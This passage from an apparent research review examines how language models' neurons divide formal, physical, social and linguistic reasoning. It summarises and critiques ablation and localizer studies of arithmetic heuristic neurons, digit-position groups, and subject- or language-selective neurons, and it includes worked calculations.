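Han and colleagues tested whether the domains emerge from the data by grouping tasks by their shared neurons, without telling the program each task's domain. They compared the groups with their own four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a chance match. The index was 0.78, so physical and social tasks mostly fell into separate groups.

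The separation between physical and social reasoning is less sharp than the overall averages suggest, however. Han and colleagues do not report the loss for each pair of domains, but the figures in the table limit what it can be. Let $L_P$ be the total loss between physical tasks and all other domains, added up over every combination of tasks in both directions. Let $L_S$, $L_F$ and $L_G$ be the same totals for social, formal and language tasks. Each total is the sum of three parts, one for each other domain, and most of the parts cancel:

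$$L_P + L_S - L_F - L_G = 2L_{PS} - 2L_{FG}$$

$L_{PS}$ is the loss between physical and social tasks, and $L_{FG}$ is the loss between formal and language tasks. The table gives totals of about 2,784 for physical, 1,901 for social, 2,558 for formal and 255 for language, so

$$L_{PS} \approx \frac{2784 + 1901 - 2558 - 255}{2} + L_{FG} = 936 + L_{FG}$$

If no pair of domains has a negative loss, $L_{FG}$ can't exceed the language total of 255. There are 162 combinations of a physical and a social task, counting both directions, so the average loss is between 5.8 and 7.4 points. That is well above the 2.5-point average across domains and close to the 7.9 points within social reasoning.

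By the same calculation, neuron overlap is roughly 4–8% between physical and social tasks, compared with 12.7% within physical reasoning and 8.6% within social reasoning. The two kinds of reasoning seem to share some neurons but also have many of their own. Some of the overlap may come from the format, since seven of the physical tasks and three of the social ones begin with two worked examples in a similar layout.

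By contrast, the average loss between formal tasks and these two domains was only 3.2 to 3.6 points. The division between formal and everyday reasoning is therefore clearer than that within everyday reasoning. This supports the view that arithmetic and commonsense depend on largely different neurons, even if commonsense has no single set of neurons.

### Could the domains come from wording or brain research?

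Han and colleagues took the domains from research on the human brain. Brain scans suggest that separate networks support language, reasoning about physical events, reasoning about other people's minds, and demanding tasks such as mathematics. Researchers have yet to test many of the 46 tasks in a scanner, so some of the assignments of tasks to domains are educated guesses. The grouping by shared neurons does not depend on these assignments, although the choice of tasks does. A set with more category and word-meaning tasks might have produced different groups.

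Tasks in the same domain also use similar words. Physical questions mention objects and materials, for example, and social questions mention people. To test whether wording could explain the result, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts instead of by neurons. The best of four similarity measures, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, matched the four domains with an index of 0.39, about half the value for neurons. After they adjusted for prompt similarity, tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks in different domains, though the effect was weakest with the sentence measure. Wording therefore explains only part of the pattern.

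These comparisons covered the prompts but not the answers. All the arithmetic tasks and many of the programming tasks have numerical answers, while the physical and social tasks have answers in words. Han and colleagues selected neurons at the last token before the answer, where neurons that help produce numbers could be especially important. Including these neurons would increase both the overlap among formal reasoning tasks and the damage from disabling the selected neurons. The same problem affects the overlap figures for AgentCoMa.

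Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters that can handle grammar but not reasoning. A model was correct on a minimal pair only if it preferred the right answer on both versions, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. GPT-2 was correct on 77% of the language pairs but only 3–9% of the pairs in the other domains, mostly because it preferred the same answer on both versions. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but hardly distinguished formal, physical and social reasoning from one another.

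That makes it unlikely that the questions or the selection method alone created the four domains. However, GPT-2 is also around 200 times smaller than the smallest main model and was not trained to follow instructions. A model of the same size that fails the tasks would be a better comparison.

### How many neurons, and what replaces them

The separation depends on how many neurons the researchers select. These results for the top 0.05% to 5% of neurons show the average overlap in all six models, and the loss of accuracy in Qwen2.5-32B:

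| Neurons selected | Overlap within domains (%) | Overlap across domains (%) | Loss within domains (points) | Loss across domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

When 5% of neurons are disabled, the loss within domains is only 2.6 times the loss across domains. Song and colleagues also disabled 5%, which helps explain why the neurons they found seemed so unspecific. The neurons with the highest scores are the most specific to a domain, and selecting more adds neurons that many tasks use.

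The choice of replacement activation matters even more. In their main experiment, Han and colleagues replaced activations with those from a question that has a different answer. This doesn't just remove information but supplies misleading information. They also tried replacing the activations with averages or zeros in Qwen2.5-32B, again using the top 0.1% of neurons. Each cell gives the loss within the domain, followed by the loss on other domains' tasks, in points:

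| Domain | Activations from the alternative question | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods of disabling neurons reduced accuracy more within the neurons' own domain than outside it, so the separation does not depend on misleading the model. But the losses became much smaller. Setting physical neurons to their average activations lowered accuracy on other physical tasks by less than two points.

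The large losses in the main experiment therefore show that these neurons influence the answer, but not that the model needs them. Other neurons may carry the same information, or each neuron may contribute too little for the model to need it. If a model can solve physical questions with its most important physical neurons held at their average activations, then finding those neurons inactive on a compound AgentCoMa question would not by itself explain a wrong answer.

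### Localizers from brain research

Neuroscientists find the brain areas involved in a particular ability by comparing brain activity in two closely matched conditions, only one of which requires that ability. Such a comparison is known as a localizer. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied three localizers to language models:

| Ability | Condition that requires it | Matched condition |
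|---|---|---|
| Language | Sentences | Lists of made-up words |
| Demanding reasoning | Hard arithmetic | Easy arithmetic |
| Theory of mind (reasoning about what others believe or want) | Stories about someone with a false belief | Stories about an outdated photograph, map or sign |

The researchers selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most between conditions and set them to zero. Setting the language units to zero severely damaged all ten models they tested. Llama 3.1 8B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so after losing random units. Without its language units, it produced "of An O of An O of".

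Disabling the units for hard arithmetic specifically affected performance on difficult mathematics problems in only three of ten models, and disabling the theory-of-mind units specifically affected performance on questions about beliefs in four of ten. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the researchers used only one benchmark for each kind of reasoning.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the reasoning tests with more benchmarks, using 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. Disabling the most active 1% of units did not lower accuracy significantly more than disabling random units. On a set of mathematics problems, disabling the least active units lowered accuracy more than disabling the most active ones.

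On all three benchmarks that tested reasoning about beliefs, disabling the units found by the arithmetic localizer also caused a larger loss than disabling those found by the theory-of-mind localizer. The simpler explanation is that the localizers failed to find the relevant units, since disabling the units they selected did no more damage than disabling random ones. The two abilities could also share units.

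The localizers may have been too narrow. Hard and easy sums both require arithmetic, so comparing them could miss the units that do arithmetic and select those that respond to larger numbers. Each theory-of-mind condition had only ten stories. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) notes that theory of mind may not be a single ability, and that neuroscientists have also located it with economic games and stories about moral intentions. Units that distinguish false beliefs from outdated photographs may not matter for other kinds of social reasoning.

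The localizer studies also examined coordinates of the running vector after each layer, whereas Han and colleagues examined neurons inside the feed-forward part. A few of those coordinates can be up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that comparing activity can easily select these outliers because all their values are large, and that setting them to zero can ruin almost any ability. Damage to outliers could therefore explain the severe language failures even if the model has no special set of language units.

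Localizers can still work when the ability is narrow and the conditions are closely matched. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used them to find units for 67 features of English grammar in seven models, and those units affected the models' grammatical performance. The negative results for mathematics and theory of mind are better evidence that the localizers are limited than that models lack specialised neurons.

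### Tasks that share an ability but few components

Hanna and colleagues instead looked for everything a model needs to perform a task. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and ten main tasks. Five of the tasks concern the form of language, such as grammar, and the rest use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which box contains an apple.

For each task they searched for a circuit, a small set of connections between parts of the model that can perform the task almost alone. To test a circuit, they run the model on a question but give every connection outside the circuit the values it has on an alternative question with a different answer. They then calculate

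$$F = \frac{m_C - m_{\varnothing}}{m - m_{\varnothing}}$$

Here $m$ is the full model's preference for the correct answer, $m_C$ is the preference with only the circuit intact, and $m_{\varnothing}$ is the preference when the whole model has the alternative values. If $m = 0.80$, $m_{\varnothing} = -0.80$ and $m_C = 0.56$, then $F = 1.36/1.60 = 0.85$. Hanna and colleagues chose the smallest circuit that reached 0.85.

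The circuits had little in common. The median Jaccard overlap between two tasks was 11%. It was also 11% when one task was about the form of language and the other came from the other group, and only 15% when both were about the form of language. The highest overlap, 43%, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to.

In Llama 3 8B, they also found a circuit for simple sums and compared it with the circuit for completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year. Both tasks involve numbers, but their circuits did not overlap especially much. Low overlap between two tasks' circuits is therefore weak evidence that the tasks need different kinds of reasoning.

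Hanna and colleagues then ran each task with another task's circuit. A circuit from the same group recovered a median of 11–14% of the model's performance, compared with 1–5% for a circuit from the other group. These figures are low, but they were enough to group all the tasks about the form of language together, which the overlaps had not done. Overlap counts every shared connection equally, whereas running a task with another task's circuit tests whether the shared connections are important to performance.

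The choice of measure can change the conclusion about the category task. Its circuit overlapped most with those for keeping track of objects and people, but its performance with circuits borrowed from other tasks grouped it with grammar. Classifying a leaf blower as electrical might therefore look like reasoning about a situation in the first analysis and language processing in the second.

None of these studies disabled neurons while a model answered a question that mixes commonsense and arithmetic. The method of Han and colleagues could be extended to such questions. Researchers could run the original garage question while giving the neurons from physical and category tasks the activations they have when a garden rake replaces the leaf blower in the question. If the model's answer moved from 5 towards 4, those neurons would be carrying information about which tools belong in the cabinet.

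The result would need a comparison, because the swapped neurons might simply affect the final number. The version with a fourth extension cord could provide one because only the total changes. If swapping the same neurons had little effect on this second pair, their role would be specific to the commonsense step.

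## What individual arithmetic neurons compute

Researchers know much more about the neurons behind arithmetic than about those behind commonsense, because sums have a single correct answer and it is easy to change their numbers one at a time and see what a neuron responds to. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models do arithmetic using many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and together make the right answer more likely. The models neither follow a general method, such as column addition, nor simply memorise sums, according to the paper, which calls this collection of rules of thumb a "bag of heuristics".

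### A bag of heuristics

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) had already narrowed the search to certain layers of GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. They swapped the outputs of whole layers between pairs of questions. At the last token, swapping the feed-forward outputs around layer 20 had a large effect if the two questions had different answers, but a much smaller one if they had the same answer, as with 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. These layers therefore carry information about the result, not just the numbers in the question.

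Nikankin and colleagues then examined single neurons in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two Llama 3 models, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 treats each whole number below 1,000 as one token, so it has to produce the entire answer at once. The researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on a random other sum, such as 21 + 17, and measured the effect:

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)} + \frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')}\right) - 1$$

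Here $r$ is the correct answer (158), $r'$ is the answer to the other sum (38), and $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the swap. If the swap halves the probability of 158 and doubles that of 38, both fractions equal 2 and the effect is 1. A swap that changes neither probability has an effect of 0.

In Llama 3 8B, few neurons had a large effect. The model still answered correctly when researchers kept only the 200 neurons with the largest effect in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of a layer, and set the other neurons in those layers to their average values. This gave a set of 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations. The sets for two operations had an average Jaccard overlap of 54%, so they shared about 70% of their neurons.

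To see what these neurons respond to, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each one's activation for pairs of numbers up to 300. They found five types of pattern:

| Type of pattern | Example of a neuron in Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|
| Range | Responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | Responds to subtractions whose result is a multiple of 8 |
| Digits | Responds to additions whose result has 6 as its tens digit |
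| Equal numbers | Responds when a number is subtracted from itself, and promotes the answer 0 |
| Several results | Responds to divisions with a result of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers. Their output often provides information for later layers rather than favouring a particular answer. Others respond to a combination of both numbers and directly raise the scores of the matching answers.

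A program assigned a neuron to a pattern if at least 60% of the sums that produced the neuron's strongest responses fitted that pattern. By this test, 91% of the important neurons fitted at least one pattern. But the list of ranges, remainders and digit patterns is long, so each neuron had many chances to match one. Ablation is a better test of whether the patterns matter.

For very small sums, the neurons can promote a single answer. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) found that the most important neurons for "3+5=" all promote "8" or "eight". Disabling all the other neurons in the later layers reduced accuracy on one-digit sums by only 3.9%.

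### One subtraction, step by step

When Llama 3 8B computes 236 − 68 = 168, one neuron in the first layer responds to numbers above 100, so it is active on 236. Another responds to numbers ending in 8, so it is active on 68. Attention then copies information about both numbers and the minus sign to the last token.

At that token, the neuron for results between 150 and 180 should be active, and so should the one for multiples of 8. Neither has to identify the exact answer. The rough sizes of the two numbers are enough to tell that the result is somewhere between 150 and 180, for example. Suppose a third neuron responds to results ending in 8. Each neuron raises the scores of all the answers that fit its pattern. With invented amounts, the scores could be:

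| Neuron | 160 | 168 | 178 | 208 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Result is a multiple of 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Result ends in 8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Only 168 fits all three patterns. It leads 178 by 0.8, which makes it about 2.2 times as likely. Without the neuron for multiples of 8, the two answers would tie at 1.9. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, so losing one usually matters less.

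Nikankin and colleagues tested this by setting all the neurons for one pattern to zero. Average accuracy fell by 29 points from 95% on sums that fitted the pattern, and by less on other sums. The model still answered many of the matching sums correctly, partly because neurons for other patterns also favoured the right answer.

In a second experiment, the researchers identified the patterns each sum fits and disabled neurons for several of those patterns at once. Accuracy fell far more than when they disabled the same number of neurons for patterns the sum doesn't fit. In Pythia, disabling 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero.

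The same account helps explain mistakes. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower.

### Units, tens and hundreds

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue that the process is more organised than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. In their account, a model solves 347 + 231 by computing 3 + 2, 4 + 3 and 7 + 1 in parallel, using a different group of neurons for each digit of the result. This is surprising in Llama 3 because 347 is a single token in that model.

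To find the groups, they gave each neuron a Fisher score for each digit position, using 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions that involved no carrying. The score is high if the neuron activates similarly for problems with the same step in that position and differently for problems without it. For example, 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 both require 7 + 1 in the units position, so a units neuron should respond similarly to both.

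They then swapped one group's activations between two sums. The answer to 347 + 231 is 578, and the answer to 261 + 512 is 773. If the model solves the first sum with the units neurons set to their values from the second, it should answer 573. The table shows how often the answer changed to exactly the predicted number, in per cent:

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
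| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49 | 19.5 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64 | 53 | 54.5 |

These rates are far above what random errors would produce, but the separation between digits is incomplete. When the researchers swapped the units neurons during addition in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the predicted answer rose by 31 points, but the probability of an answer in which the tens digit had also changed rose by 11 points. The results may also look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers used whichever Fisher-score threshold worked best for each group.

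Together, the addition groups contained on average about 60% of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Swapping so many neurons could easily disrupt the whole answer, but the main effect was usually on the intended digit.

Carrying seems to depend on something other than the units neurons. In 347 + 415 = 762, the model has to carry 1 from 7 + 5. If the units neurons also controlled the carry, copying their activations from this sum into 347 + 231 would change the answer from 578 to 582. Instead, the copying raised the probability of 572, which has the new units digit but no carry, much more than that of 582.

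The two accounts are at least partly compatible. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristics are parts of the digit groups. Among the highest-scoring neurons, they found one in the units group that responds to even results and one in the hundreds group that responds to results from 900 to 999. The units digit determines whether a number is even, and the hundreds digit determines whether a three-digit number is at least 900.

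Other heuristics don't fit into a single digit group. Whether a three-digit number is a multiple of 8 depends on all three digits. For example, 168 is a multiple of 8, but 268 and 178 are not. Whether a number falls in the range from 150 to 180 depends on both the hundreds and the tens. A search for neurons sensitive to one digit position could easily miss the neurons that implement these heuristics, but a search based on effects on the answer would find them. So the digit groups probably describe only part of the bag of heuristics.

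Both kinds of neuron could rely on the same representation of numbers. *Close enough?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models represented numbers with repeating waves. A slowly changing wave indicates a number's rough size, which would help detect ranges, and a wave that repeats every ten numbers indicates the last digit.

The digit groups also depend on how a model writes numbers. Gemma 2 9B produces one digit at a time, so it needs only the hundreds digit to begin a three-digit answer. At that point, Baeumel and colleagues found a large group for the hundreds digit, a smaller one for the tens digit, and none for the units digit. Their study did not cover multiplication or division.

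### Symbols, code and word problems

Arithmetic neurons identified using bare sums are relevant to the garage question only if the model also uses them when a sum appears in text. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in Llama 3 8B and the 3B and 1B versions of Llama 3.2. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, Python code and short word problems.

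For each format and operation, they used attribution patching at the last token of the prompt to find 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, then measured the exact effect of swapping each candidate's activation. They used only problems that the model answered correctly. Many neurons were important in all three formats. The overlap was highest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as they added less important ones.

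In Llama 3 8B, the shared set for addition had 784 neurons. If these come from the top 200 in each of the last 16 layers, they make up about a quarter of the 3,200 neurons selected for each format. Three random sets of 3,200 neurons would share less than one neuron on average. The shared sets for the other three operations had 733 to 803 neurons.

Naganna and colleagues then tested whether the model needs the shared neurons. As they set more of these neurons to their average activations, support for the correct answer fell quickly, while doing the same to random neurons had little effect. They also did the opposite, keeping the shared neurons intact and setting all the other neurons in the later layers to their averages. For addition and subtraction, keeping sets based on roughly the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer restored nearly normal performance, while multiplication and division needed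 larger sets. Both tests left the earlier layers and all attention intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient only for the last part of the calculation.

The format still affects accuracy. Llama 3 8B solved 97% of multiplications in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems. When the model solved a calculation in code or words but not in symbols, Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

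They conclude that the failures come mostly from different activations in the same neurons, not from the use of different neurons. The experiment shows that the model can use these neurons' output in either format. But the copied activations already contain information about the correct answer, so copying them could correct a failure whatever its cause. For example, copying the late activations could repair the answer even if the model had misread a number in an earlier layer.

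The shared neurons also tend to respond to similar patterns in each format. For addition, 54% matched exactly the same types of pattern in all three formats, versus about 5% expected by chance. For the other operations, 20–25% did. Llama 3.1 8B also reuses some of its addition neurons for hours, months and weekdays, according to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026).

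Models may move numbers to these neurons differently in each format. *All for One* (2025) identified a small set of attention connections that carry the numbers in a bare sum to the last token. Naganna and colleagues note that these connections are not enough for word problems or code, which may require additional processing.

The neurons for bare sums should therefore take part in a word problem, at least once the model has identified the numbers and the operation. The same should hold for the garage question, so the addition itself could account for much of the overlap between compound and arithmetic neurons in AgentCoMa, even when the model has sorted the tools correctly.

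The heuristic neurons respond to particular numbers and results, so a compound question should share more of them with its own arithmetic sub-question than with an unrelated sum. But if the models output only an option letter in the QRNCA analysis, neurons that promote the token "5" would have contributed only indirectly to that letter. QRNCA may therefore have found arithmetic neurons that are partly different from those in the bag of heuristics.

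### Arithmetic neurons in written reasoning

All these experiments examined answers that the model gives immediately. Rai and Yao (2024), in *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens*, instead studied chains of thought in Llama-2-7B, using GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. They collected highly active neurons and had GPT-4 judge whether the words each one promotes relate to arithmetic reasoning. They identified 113 such neurons, including 65 for logical connectors such as "therefore" and 18 for addition.

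These neurons differ from those in the bag of heuristics. One of the addition neurons promotes "+", "plus" and "and", along with their Chinese and Japanese equivalents. Such a neuron can help the model write an equation without helping it calculate the result.

Rai and Yao counted a neuron as active if its activation was among the ten highest in its layer. Neurons for logical connectors were often active at the start of a sentence, while arithmetic neurons were mostly active at numbers and symbols. Both kinds tended to stay active for several tokens.

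The worked examples in the prompt affected how often the neurons were active. The table shows how many times they were active while the model read eight examples, and the model's accuracy on new problems:

| Examples in the prompt | Addition neurons | Logical-connector neurons | All 113 neurons | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 599 | 226 | 1,119 | 16.8 |
| Without equations | 449 | 207 | 842 | 12.6 |
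| Without explanations in words | 450 | 85 | 783 | 13.4 |
| With wrong numbers as results | 601 | 221 | 1,139 | 16.5 |
| With unrelated words as results | 543 | 240 | 1,087 | 7.6 |

Removing the equations or the explanations from the examples in the prompt reduced both neuron activity and accuracy, though prompts without explanations are also shorter and so have fewer tokens at which a neuron can be active. When the examples instead contained equations with nonsensical results, such as "21 − 15 = Dawson", accuracy fell by more than half while the neurons remained almost as active as before. So active arithmetic neurons don't mean that the model is reasoning correctly.

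Disabling the 113 neurons with noise reduced accuracy more than disabling random ones, but the method didn't work on a newer model, Llama 3 8B, where adding a little noise to 10 to 20 random neurons reduced accuracy from 45% to below 2%. Rai and Yao think the noise pushed the model into a state that normal text never produces.

More recent work has looked for practical uses of neurons in written reasoning. *NEAT* (2026), for example, is a neuron-based method for ending reasoning early. None of these studies shows whether the neurons for ranges, remainders and digits activate when a model writes the result of a calculation within a longer chain of thought. Naganna and colleagues' results make this likely, but their word problems had no written steps.

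### Removing the weights for mathematics

*Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tests more broadly what written mathematical reasoning depends on. The researchers disabled individual weights, including weights in the attention layers, instead of whole neurons. Each neuron in a Llama model has thousands of weights, so this method can remove one of a neuron's functions and leave others intact.

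They scored each weight by multiplying its absolute size by the strength of its input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

$W_{ij}$ is the weight, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the overall strength of input $j$ across the tokens of a question. They added up the scores over 500 mathematics problems and, separately, over 500 questions on reading comprehension or general knowledge. They then set to zero the weights that scored highest for mathematics, except those that also scored highly on the other questions.

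In all five models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, removing the weights important for mathematics but not for other tasks eliminated nearly all ability to solve the mathematics problems. Reading comprehension and general knowledge declined only about as much as they did after removing the same number of random weights. Removing the shared weights as well made the models lose their other abilities too. Mathematics therefore depends on many weights that other tasks also need, and on some that are more specific to it.

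In Llama 3.2 1B, the mathematics-specific weights made up less than 2% of the model and were spread fairly evenly across the layers, whereas the neurons in the bag of heuristics are in the later layers. The wider spread could be because solving a word problem also involves identifying the relevant quantities and planning the steps.

In one example, Betty has half of the $100 she needs for a wallet. Her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much. Before the weights were removed, the model worked out that she needs $5 more. Afterwards, it repeated that her grandparents gave her $15 until it reached its output limit. The failure began before the final calculation, so the removed weights do more than add and subtract.

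The mathematics problems mostly required long written solutions, while most of the other tests were multiple-choice, so some of the damage could be to writing out a chain of steps rather than to mathematics. However, the damaged model could still write a fluent paragraph about a medical diagnosis, and the models also did badly on a multiple-choice mathematics test, both of which count against this explanation.

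Increasing the specific weights by 1–10% instead raised accuracy on GSM8K by 3 to 6 percentage points, with no meaningful loss on the other tasks. Christ and colleagues chose the increase and the number of weights that worked best for each model, so the gain may be somewhat exaggerated.

They also tested the damaged models on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, three benchmarks of commonsense reasoning. The models mostly kept their performance, so at least some of what they need for mathematics is not essential for commonsense. Christ and colleagues did not try the reverse, removing weights specific to commonsense and testing the models on mathematics.

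## Evidence that reasoning types share neurons, and why studies disagree

Removing the weights most specific to mathematics left commonsense reasoning largely intact, and Han and colleagues found mostly different neurons for formal and everyday reasoning. Some other researchers have found hardly any neurons that specialise in a field of knowledge, and others have found that unrelated tasks share many of their most important neurons. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies selected and compared neurons.

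### Academic subjects and languages

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, looked for neurons that a model uses for only one field. They studied Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, which together have 939,008 neurons. They compared four groups of exam subjects: quantitative subjects (including mathematics, physics and logic), biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. Separately, they compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

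For each neuron, they averaged the size of its activation over all the tokens in texts from one field. The neuron's selectivity for field $d$ is this average, $M_d$, as a share of the total for all four fields:

$$\sigma_d = \frac{M_d}{M_1 + M_2 + M_3 + M_4}$$

A neuron that is equally active in all four fields scores 25% for each. Armstrong and colleagues counted a neuron as strongly selective if it scored above 60% for one field, which means it is more than 4.5 times as active there as its average across the other three. They excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest overall activity, because disabling these damages performance in everything.

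No neuron passed 60% for a subject. In each model, 99% of neurons scored below 39%, so they were less than twice as active for their preferred subject as for the others. For languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons passed 60%.

A probe, here a simple classifier trained on the models' activations, still identified the subject of a question more than 85% of the time. A probe can do this without any specialised neurons by adding up small differences across many neurons. Suppose the average activation of each of 100 neurons differs by 0.2 standard deviations between two subjects, and the neurons vary independently. A probe would identify the subject 54% of the time from one neuron and 84% of the time from all 100.

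Averaging over every token also makes subject neurons harder to find. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 except on one in a hundred tokens of biomedical questions, where it reaches 10. Its average is about 0.2 for biomedicine and 0.1 for each of the other subjects, so it scores only 40%. A neuron for Chinese can reach a high score much more easily because it can be active on nearly every token of a Chinese text.

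### What disabling the selective neurons did

For each field, Armstrong and colleagues set the most selective 2% of neurons to zero. They compared the damage with that from the same number of randomly chosen neurons:

$$\Delta = L(\text{selective neurons disabled}) - L(\text{random neurons disabled})$$

For languages and code, $L$ is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Disabling a language's neurons raised $L$ for that language by an average of 1.8 to 3.4 beyond the random baseline, depending on the model, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of 6 to 29. The average effect on other languages was close to zero.

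For subjects, Armstrong and colleagues measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Disabling a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points on that subject and 3 to 8 points on the others, again beyond the random baseline. They call this pattern flat and report a ratio between the two losses of at most 2.4 in any model. But that conflicts with their own ranges. The model with the smallest loss on other subjects (3.1 points) lost at least 12.1 points on the neurons' own subject, a ratio of at least 3.9. The subject neurons seem somewhat specific, though far less so than the language neurons.

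The exception was elementary science, whose neurons affected every subject. Its questions draw on general vocabulary and common sense, which the other subjects may also need.

The sets of subject neurons hardly overlapped either. For five of the six pairs of subjects, the Jaccard overlap was at most 0.15%, well below the 1% expected by chance for sets of this size. The score makes low overlap almost inevitable, because raising a neuron's share for one subject lowers its shares for the others. Two sets can therefore share almost no neurons even when disabling either one harms both tasks. The 3% overlap between arithmetic and commonsense neurons in AgentCoMa calls for similar caution, since QRNCA also favours neurons that few questions share.

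### Code neurons and word problems

Armstrong and colleagues then tested the models on 150 GSM8K word problems with each set of language or code neurons disabled. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Neurons disabled | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
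| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Disabling the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than disabling random neurons did, even though the problems are in English. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that arithmetic and code tasks share neurons.

The code neurons may carry out calculations, but they may also respond to numbers, symbols and line breaks, which are common in both programs and written solutions. Armstrong and colleagues did not test the damaged models on commonsense questions. The result therefore shows that code and mathematical word problems share important neurons, but not that these neurons are specific to formal reasoning.

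### The training-data explanation

Armstrong and colleagues argue that separate neurons form only where the training data use different tokens. Chinese and English text share few tokens, so training on Chinese repeatedly adjusts some neurons while leaving those for English mostly unchanged. Questions about cells and questions about differential equations are both in English and share much of their vocabulary and grammar, so training on either changes many of the same neurons.

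The explanation is plausible, but the study did not vary the training data. The most direct support is that removing the Chinese neurons reduced GSM8K accuracy by 10 points in Llama but had little effect in the other two models. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to different amounts of Chinese mathematics in the training data, but they presume this difference without measuring it. Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, so Llama's training data seems unlikely to have contained more Chinese mathematics than Qwen's. With 150 problems and a single set of random neurons, a 10-point difference is also barely distinguishable from chance.

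The explanation also conflicts with the separation that Han and colleagues found between physical and social reasoning, since both kinds of question were in ordinary English. Their vocabulary differed, but prompt similarity explained only part of the separation. A better test would train one small model on a mix of English questions from different subjects, and another on the same questions rewritten with a different invented vocabulary for each subject. If the explanation is right, only the second model should develop separate neurons for each subject.

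### Capability neurons

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, argue that neurons correspond to general capabilities rather than individual facts. They first rephrased 1,000 facts and used Dai and colleagues' method to locate the "knowledge neurons" for each phrasing in GPT-J. Two phrasings of the same fact shared only 37% of their neurons on average, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 27.5%.

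If QRNCA is similarly sensitive to wording, the 39% overlap between compound and arithmetic questions in AgentCoMa could be close to the maximum.

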